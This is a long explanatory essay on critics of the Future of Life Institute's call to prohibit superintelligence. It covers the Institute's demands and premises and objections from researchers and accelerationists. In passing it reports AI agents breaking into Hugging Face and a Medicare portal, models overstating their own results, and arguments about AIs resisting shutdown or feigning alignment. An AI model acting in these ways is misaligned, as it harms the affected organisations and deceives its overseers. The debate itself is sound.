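# Critics of the Future of Life Institute's demand to prohibit superintelligence

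## What the Institute has demanded since 2023, and its argument

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Founded in 2014, it employs about 35 people in the United States and Europe. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is its "founder and chair" (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, is president and chief executive. Since 2025 the Institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but several leading AI companies have said they want to build one.

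Critics of the demand agree on little else. They include accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is good in itself or the best protection against harm, some researchers who have spent their careers on the dangers of AI, and some scholars of AI ethics who think discussion of superintelligence distracts from harms that AI does today. Exactly what they reject depends on the wording of the demand, which has changed several times, and on the Institute's argument, which is spread over many documents.

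### From six months to two conditions

The Institute's first demand came in an open letter dated 22 March 2023 (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024), which called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then the strongest model from the company OpenAI. (Training is the costly stage in which many specialised chips adjust a model's billions of numbers until it does its tasks well.) The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and if the laboratories did not manage it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted the full text in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), more than 30,000 people signed the letter, but Silicon Valley ignored it.

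The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request was narrow. The pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market, only the few companies able to train models at the scale it covered. The Institute thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules the letter asked for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the companies would at least use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely.

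The letter already included the condition that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be ..." and their risks manageable. But the pause it demanded didn't depend on that condition, and could have ended after six months whether or not anyone had gained that confidence.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published on 5 March, Aguirre (2025) asked governments to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means something like human-level AI, but Aguirre defines it more exactly as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls Tool AI, under rules that tighten as the risk grows. Against superintelligence he proposed a hard cap on computation.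 No model's output should rest on more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), more than any model had then used, and no model should run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. For AGI he relied more on liability and licensing. He set no date for reopening the gates, which would stay closed until people had "the scientific understanding and governance capacity" to go further safely, and the choice would then belong to "humanity as a whole".

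The Future of Life Institute made those two ideas formal conditions in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition could be lifted only if both conditions were met. The Statement has since gathered 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

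The Institute has been a little loose about what it is asking for. Its launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026 on its website, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than "essentially all". The release quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. The Institute's newsletter later carried the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Russell and Tegmark may disagree only about the word. A prohibition, as the Institute uses the term, ends when its stated conditions are met rather than after a set time, as a pause would, so it can be called either a ban or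 a safety requirement.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated the conditions in March 2026 with one verb changed. It was developed in workshops that the Institute helped to coordinate, and its backers include unions, churches, conservative media figures and progressive groups. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, counts 33 principles in it. One of them, "No Superintelligence Race", would keep the prohibition until there is consensus that development "can be done safely and controllably", where the Statement had "will be done". On a strict reading, the new wording is weaker because proof that a safe method exists would satisfy it, even without assurance that developers would use that method. The difference may be unintentional. A neighbouring principle, "No Reckless Architectures", has no end condition. It rules out AI systems designed so that they can copy themselves,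 "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

Signing the declaration is weaker evidence of support for a prohibition than signing the Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in the version from the New Orleans meeting of 26 to 28 January, states that signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Someone who signed for the sake of child protection has not necessarily endorsed all the other principles.

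By September 2026 the Institute was pressing a more immediate demand, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. In a *Statement* of 24 September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026) told every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm (and executives criminally liable if it is significant), bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, and impose "a halt to the development of the most dangerous capabilities", above all recursive self-improvement. Four days later the Institute's global director of policy asked for somewhat less. In a *Statement* responding to a call by heads of state, Brakel (2026) wanted countries to press companies "to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". The limit would last "until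 the research to make it safe has been done", an idea he took from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel set no condition besides research and did not mention public consent.

The Future of Life Institute's newest proposal is a law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which Hamza Chaudhry wrote and the Institute published on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

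Replacing an end date with conditions changes who has to do the persuading. After a six-month pause, training resumes by default even if nobody has learned anything, and anyone who wants more time has to argue for it. A prohibition stays in place until the companies produce the consensus and win over the public.

### Six premises

The Institute has never published its case as a numbered argument. It takes about six premises to get from the state of AI research to the conclusion that people should campaign, now, for a prohibition:

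1. Someone may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody now knows how to control it.
3. Waiting loses less than it saves.
4. Governments can enforce a prohibition without doing greater harm.
5. Nothing weaker will do, the companies' own restraint included.
6. Demanding a prohibition in public helps, and does no greater harm elsewhere.

A critic who rejects any one of these can reject the conclusion, but may well accept part of it. For instance, someone who doubts only the last can want the prohibition as much as Tegmark does.

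Aguirre's evidence on timing in *Keep the Future Human* is mostly about AGI. He cites forecasters with good track records who gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within one to two years and 50 per cent within two to five, counting from early 2025. He adds that the companies planned to multiply their computation many times over, and that some already had their next models. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, with a runaway once AI systems match human researchers at AI research. But he writes that this step is "not a law of nature", and that a few developers who felt no pressure to race could still hold it back. The forecasts are hard to score because they concern AGI "by some definition". However, the premise is worded only with "may", and the Institute allowed in 2023 that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". Its case for caution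 does not need certainty about dates.

Aguirre makes two claims about controlling superintelligence, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that nobody can do this today. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line, and the result is an enormous set of numbers that no one can read. He observes that building a more powerful aeroplane takes a better understanding of flight, whereas companies can build a more powerful AI without understanding it any better than the last one. As he describes it, their plan is to have each generation of AI help align the next (make it reliably do what people want), and he thinks this assumes what needs to be shown.

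The bolder claim is that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than you do. He also invokes Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors". He writes that this "approaches a mathematical fact", but grants in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than real mathematics and that some quite different design might yet come with provable guarantees. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarised his later paper on the subject, *Control Inversion*, as showing that superintelligence would absorb power from its creators instead of granting it to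 them.

The argument for the prohibition requires only the modest claim. The bolder claim conflicts with the prohibition's own terms, which would end it once there is a scientific consensus on safety. If control is impossible in principle, no honest consensus of that kind will ever form, and the prohibition is in effect permanent.

Aguirre thinks delaying superintelligence would do little harm, chiefly because he expects Tool AI to deliver most of the benefits people hope for from it. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. If biologists and doctors have such tools, he argues, "we may lose surprisingly little". He acknowledges that cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". His deciding reason for accepting it is that people who wait can still build superintelligence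 once they know how to do it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas people who rush and get it wrong won't get another chance. The word "almost" allows for those who would die in the meantime, but Aguirre doesn't estimate how many there would be.

His case for enforcement rests on hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, one firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, and a handful of others, Nvidia among them, design them. Rules for those few companies could therefore reach nearly all large-scale AI. The chips themselves could do much of the checking:

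- A chip can prove roughly where it is. It answers a signed message, and since no signal outruns light, a reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away.
- A chip can refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A chip can run on a meter and stop when its licence runs out, so that a regulator can switch off a model by declining to renew.

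The prohibition can work only if China and the United States each first decide, for their own reasons, that they do not want superintelligence. They would then make an agreement that includes verification.

Aguirre acknowledges weaknesses in his scheme. Researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation. In image recognition, the amount needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 10^25 in five years, the level at which his scheme only starts to require reports. The cap would have to keep falling, and would cover more and more ordinary hardware. He also expects protests about privacy, and remarks that within a single country the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". It is also unclear how ready the technology is. In 2025 he wrote that the relevant chips already had the features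 for a first version. Eighteen months later, Brakel was asking countries to "ramp up investment in hardware verification technology" so that a deal between China and the United States might eventually become possible.

The Institute's view of the AI companies has hardened more than any other part of its argument. In 2023 it asked the laboratories to pause, and governments to step in if they did not. It supposed that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. Aguirre says a race towards AGI can end in four ways: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the rest, the racers wreck each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks that winning would require a power so alarming that rivals would attack first, and that in the last case the AI wins. That leaves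 stopping, but "no participant can stop unilaterally", since each fears what the others will do. In a summary of a model bill on strict liability (liability that does not depend on proof of fault), the Future of Life Institute (2026) likened frontier AI development to blasting and the storage of explosives, and wrote that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care.

But the Institute also asks for many weaker measures, including that liability bill, so "nothing weaker will do" has to mean that weaker measures help but do not suffice. Aguirre's statements only partly fit that reading. He says that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risk. He also says that very high liability would likely lead companies not to develop full AGI until they could make it safe, which is the result he hopes for. If he is right about that, a weaker measure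 might achieve much of what the prohibition is meant to achieve.

The remaining premise is that campaigning can build political will. The Superintelligence Statement is meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A view is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A minister who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet while colleagues seem unworried, but may speak up after seeing a long public list of names. In his essay, Aguirre calls political will the "key missing ingredient" and expects it to come either from intense advocacy or from a serious disaster that AI causes.

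The Institute now cites the American midterm elections as proof that campaigning works. In a *Statement* of 5 November, Kleinman (2026) said that "the pro-human movement is winning", because voters in states of both parties had backed candidates who ran on regulating AI. Those results are evidence about regulation, and Kleinman mentions AI companions for children, lost jobs and unwanted data centres but not superintelligence. On other harms, the Institute answered early on that present and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive challenges", and listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons.

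### Two questions for a critic

Two questions make the objections to all this easier to compare. First, would you keep the ban if every country and company obeyed it, and nobody had spent money, given up liberty or traded political favours to get it? Second, would you keep it as governments would really enforce it, with inspectors, chip controls and some cheating?

A critic who would reject even a ban that cost nothing and worked perfectly objects to the aim. A critic who would accept that ban but not the real one objects to the remedy. A critic who would accept both agrees with the substance of the demand, meaning its aim and remedy, and can object only to the strategy: when or how the Institute makes the demand, or whom it makes it with. "Cost nothing" refers only to obtaining and enforcing the ban. The world would still lose whatever superintelligence would have given it, and a critic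 has to weigh that loss when answering.

Nearly everyone who would oppose a ban that imposed no burdens would also oppose a burdensome one, so opposing both does not by itself amount to two separate objections. A critic's opposition to the real ban is a separate objection only if the critic would still oppose it after coming to accept its aim.

The first of three hypothetical critics is a privacy lawyer who would be delighted if nobody ever built superintelligence, and who would readily keep a ban that had no drawbacks. But she thinks that chips that report their location and that a regulator can control remotely would give governments the power to shut off everyone's computers, and that governments would not give up that power. She objects to how the ban would be enforced, so a verification method she found acceptable would resolve her objection.

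A safety engineer at an AI company would keep the ban in both cases. He thinks the chip controls are tolerable and the danger is real. But he also thinks his employer is close to accepting outside testing, and that talk of prohibition makes his managers stop listening. He objects only to the strategy, and might sign the Statement if the testing deal collapsed.

An economist who expects superintelligence to end poverty, and who regards each year of delay as a disaster for the poor, would oppose a ban even if it needed no enforcement. She would also oppose a ban enforced by a treaty over chips, because the treaty would let two governments decide who may compute. If she were persuaded that Tool AI would end poverty just as fast, she would accept the first ban but still reject the treaty, so her objections to the aim and to the means of enforcing it need separate answers.

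The lawyer's answer, and the economist's answer to the second question, also depend on which ban they have in mind, since a critic could accept one design and reject another. Aguirre proposes caps on computation and says he would also endorse a stricter plan that puts all frontier development under a single international body. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets the threshold at systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is far below the Institute's own definition.

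## The objection that superintelligence is not coming or not dangerous

Many critics see nothing to ban because they reject the Institute's premise that someone may build superintelligence soon, or its premise that nobody knows how to control it. They may believe that present methods cannot produce superintelligence, that it is possible but a long way off, or that it would not be especially dangerous if it came. People often conflate these three beliefs, although evidence against one may not affect the others. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are a dead end may still expect some other kind of machine to be lethal.

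### Whether present methods can build it

In September 2026, several employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said online that the kind of AI they were building might kill billions of people within a few years. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, replied the next day that Anthropic couldn't build such a thing. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines", that they may not be possible, and that they would require many key inventions if they are. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn by predicting text, and Newport says that making these models bigger "won't be nearly enough". The companies reply that their models will work out the remaining inventions by programming better versions of themselves. Newport, who gives few technical details himself, calls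 this a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expects machines to overtake people eventually, but he thinks they will need an internal model of how the world behaves. He left Meta to found a company that would build one. He thinks people learn most of what they know about the world by watching and handling it, and that text is a poor substitute. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. He also argues that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer *n* tokens long stays correct with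 probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 tries.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing label for a mixture of unrelated technologies, and a language model as a machine that produces plausible strings of words, to which readers supply the meaning. Bender had illustrated this idea with a thought experiment in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them from the pattern of signals alone. It does well at small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never had anything to connect the words to.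 On this view, people who promise superintelligence and people who fear it are both promoting a product that doesn't exist.

Events since then have weakened most of these arguments. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If each line of the long version had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, its chance of being correct under LeCun's formula would have been about one in 36 million.

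The formula fails here because it assumes that errors can't be corrected. When Lean rejects a step, the model can try another, so a mistake delays the proof but doesn't ruin it. LeCun could answer that a language model with a proof checker attached is no longer just a language model. That's true, but companies build such combinations, so a limit on unaided language models is little reassurance about what they will build next.

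The proof also poses a problem for *The AI Con*, because Lean accepted the text and does not fill in meaning as a generous reader might. Bender and Hanna could still argue that handling symbols correctly is different from understanding them. But the Institute defines superintelligence by the tasks a system can do, so a machine could qualify without understanding or consciousness. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* raised the question of consciousness in 2023, when it found little evidence that AI was anywhere near the "nonhuman minds" of the pause letter.

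Scores on broader tests have risen almost as much. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many disciplines and meant to stay ahead of the models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Anyone who argued in early 2025 that this kind of system could not answer expert-level questions was proved wrong in under two years.

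LeCun's point about seeing and handling the world has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. These failures are odd for a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a machine that outperformed everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks could not have them.

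AI has now passed most of the specific limits that critics named. Newport's conclusion itself still stands, because only building a superintelligence would refute it outright, and nobody has built one.

### Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has a more general doubt that would apply to any method. He set it out in an exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and offered written arguments instead.

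Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand intelligence. He says they treat it as a scale of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans, and extend it to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

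Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that, in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and later models will at some point surpass humans. He grants that progress must level off somewhere, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just short of human level.

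Alexander then goes through Pinker's past forecasts, beginning in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected later models to manage it, and says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander writes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

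Alexander's last step is to argue that different mental abilities tend to go together. People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander points out that Pinker has written well about *g*, and that researchers have found something like it in rats, in non-human primates and across animal species. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training for those things.

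Alexander clearly has the stronger case on the forecasts, but it is less clear that he has refuted Pinker's account of intelligence. Later models have had more data and computation than earlier ones, so one would expect their skills to improve together, but large gaps can still remain, as the results of Kelly and colleagues show. The examples also don't answer Pinker's remark about observation and experiment, because Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are mathematical problems, which don't require a laboratory. To learn how a new virus spreads, a machine would need observations or experiments, and the virus would limit how quickly it could get results.

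But Pinker is arguing against "perfect omniscience", and the Institute's premise requires much less. Human scientists are limited by the need to run experiments too. A system that designed better experiments than any of them, and learned more from each result, would already meet the definition of superintelligence.

### Whether it is far off

Pinker's long rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which the machine releases its biological weapons, and notes that 2027, the year its forecasters had thought most likely, was "about six weeks from now". This is a little unfair, since the scenario puts the killing in mid-2030 and the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027. Marcus responded to a similar prediction in September, after a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human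 species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but tells readers not to worry about extinction.

Both may be right without contradicting the Institute's premise, which concerns when someone may build superintelligence and doesn't predict when anyone will die. The same is true of complaints about the percentages that people in the field give for AI disasters. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange by Robbins (2026), quotes Pinker as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, with no date. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, a blog post by wennerberg (2026), reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 per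 cent for AI killing everyone within a decade, and that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps 20 per cent for AI disrupting normal life within a single year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. These figures are guesses about different events over different periods.

The philosopher Dan Williams states the doubt more usefully in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He notes that each of the usual claims about superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. You can accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI and still doubt that it will do most of that work within a few years.

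Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rebuild their plants around the new source of power. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to be slow to adopt anything that fails unpredictably. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if laboratories keep making rapid progress.

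This is a persuasive account of the economy, and the reliability results from *Humanity's First Exam* support it, but it offers little reassurance about a machine inside a laboratory. Newport describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI took agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), gave them dangerous features, removed restrictions and let many of them loose to do well on a hacking test. This led to a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this was an experiment and not a product, hospital boards and cautious customers had no say in it.

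How near superintelligence is depends mostly on recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects that an AI will be able to match an AI company's research staff in 2027, according to wennerberg. The best evidence against such an early date is Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but still fell short of it.

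This fits well with Pinker's point about experiments. A proof checker gives a model an exact verdict on every step, whereas a training method has to be tried out, at some expense, and the results are noisy, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in AI research. But the test only shows what a few models could do in the autumn of 2026, and the history of Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a low score may not be a lasting limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, similarly warns against treating any list of what AI will do as fixed. That week, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid change of encryption methods after recent advances in code-breaking.

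The word "may" also makes the premise hard to refute. To deny it, a critic has to be confident that nobody will build superintelligence soon, and reasonable doubt about the forecasts is not enough. Epoch's results justify a longer estimate, but not as much confidence as Newport expresses.

### Whether it would be dangerous

The remaining claim is that a superintelligence would do what people wanted, or at least would have no reason to hurt them. Pinker made the classic argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't determine what the end is. He argued that humans like to dominate one another because natural selection made them competitive. Nobody has bred machines that way, so he thought people who fear a power-hungry AI were attributing a human vice to a tool. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the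 same argument in 2019.

Safety researchers agree that intelligence is separate from goals, but draw the opposite conclusion. Their argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to reach if you stay switched on, acquire resources and keep others from interfering, so a capable system might do all of these without any lust for power. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker mocked the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* replied that Pinker seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. An agent can break into a company's servers because their contents would help it score well on a test, without having any ambitions about the company.

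Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to remake the world but stupid enough to misread an instruction. His example of a preposterous scenario is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, including human bodies. Here too the other side has a slightly different worry, mainly that the machine would understand its makers but have other aims, because training had rewarded something close to what they wanted but not quite the same. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended.

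Robbins's satire records another disagreement, between Pinker, who is reassured that AI needs chips and electricity that people provide, and Alexander, who thinks people will hand over control of them. This dispute seems more important because it can't be settled by thinking about the machine alone. If a system needs human help, it is safe only as long as people would notice a reason to refuse that help.

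Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on engineering controls than on an AI's alignment. They list audits, monitoring, access limits and automatic cut-offs, all of which other industries use. They add that no organisation would give an AI an important job before it had behaved well in less important ones. *AI 2027* centres on a possible flaw in this argument, an AI that behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved". The argument therefore depends on whether good behaviour in minor jobs is evidence of good behaviour in important ones, given that the AI may be able to tell them apart.

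Recent accidents don't settle whether superintelligence is coming or dangerous. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) uses an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal to argue that the true danger is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Newport says nearly the same about the attacks on Hugging Face, which he compares to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will get through. If they are right, ordinary care would have prevented both incidents. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that controls can work, but casts doubt on their expectation that companies will use them.

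Critics have asked since the first letter what evidence there could be that something nobody has built would be uncontrollable. In 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, complained in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that the pause letter had no clear argument, only rhetorical questions, and "provided no evidence" that advanced language models threaten human existence. She quoted LeCun, who was then comparing such fears to an apocalyptic religion. The same spring, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* published Pinker's complaint that the whole discussion was a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another".

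Weiss-Blatt was largely right about the letter, which cited some research in its notes but did not argue the steps itself. One of the papers it cited was "Stochastic Parrots", which Bender had co-written, and she and her co-authors promptly rejected the letter in a statement about present harms. Aguirre's 2025 essay does argue the steps, so Weiss-Blatt's charge no longer fits the Institute's case as a whole.

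In a later version of the complaint, the AI company Mechanize objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers parables instead of a theory that data could falsify. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, one reader's annotated response, replies that the book's argument is easy to state chapter by chapter. It says, for instance, that people can't read an AI's reasons from its internals and that an AI's goals only loosely match what its trainers wanted. Researchers can test both claims on existing systems, but they can't test the final step, from loosely matched goals to catastrophe, by experiment.

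*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey shows that the worry is not confined to a fringe, but expert opinion is only weak evidence that the worry is justified.

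AI's mathematical results make premise 1 much harder to deny but leave premise 2 about where it was, so the Institute can't treat each new theorem as further proof that AI is uncontrollable. The Riemann proof is somewhat encouraging for control. It runs to 17.4 million lines, more than anyone could have read through, and it shows that people can safely rely on such work provided they can state exactly what counts as correct and have a machine check it. But nobody has written a specification in Lean for running a company well or treating people decently. Checking tasks like these depends on human judgement, which a superintelligence would by definition surpass.

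### Impossible, but harmful to ban

A critic who says both that superintelligence is impossible and that banning it would be a disaster needs to explain what harm the ban would do. A law against perpetual-motion machines, for example, would not harm engineers, because they cannot build such machines anyway.

The usual explanation for opposing a ban on something that may never exist is that inspectors can't test for superintelligence directly, so a law has to restrict something they can measure, and that will also catch ordinary AI. Aguirre's cap on computation would stop any model that exceeded it, however limited the model's abilities, and the lower threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill might worry the maker of a good office assistant. This position is consistent, but it is an objection to the method of the ban, not its aim. A critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason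 to refuse a ban that covered nothing else and cost nothing to enforce. Someone who thinks it is a century away would lose very little by such a ban, at least for now. Of the critics here, only those who expect superintelligence to be both possible and safe have a strong reason to object to the aim.

Someone can also accept the danger and still reject the Institute's conclusion. In Robbins's summary, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, but that governments should not ban it, although Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails.

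Newport is the most certain of these critics that superintelligence is a fairy tale, but his practical position is closer to the Institute's than that view suggests. He thinks the pursuit does harm even if it can never succeed, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about what they damage on the way. He wants outside intervention against the companies, whose staff he considers "far too weird" to reform themselves. He denies that this would hold back AI in general or give China the lead, arguing that language models are only one branch of the field and that the systems that predict protein structures or drive cars owe little to them. He would like the industry to make useful products under ordinary safety rules, much like Aguirre's Tool AI.

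## The objection that delay would cost more than it saves

Accelerationists agree with the Institute that much more powerful AI is possible, but they want it sooner. They reject the premise that delay would prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that people die every day of diseases a more intelligent civilisation could cure, so a ban would also have victims, even if no one could identify them.

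### Deaths by delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has since helped fund election campaigns against AI regulation, made the bluntest version of the argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, only technology can keep making people richer. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, so nearly all the gain goes to everyone else. He thinks AI would speed up this growth and also save lives directly. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

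The argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths and end much poverty.
2. Each year of delay forgoes a year of that benefit.
3. Whoever causes the delay is answerable for the loss.

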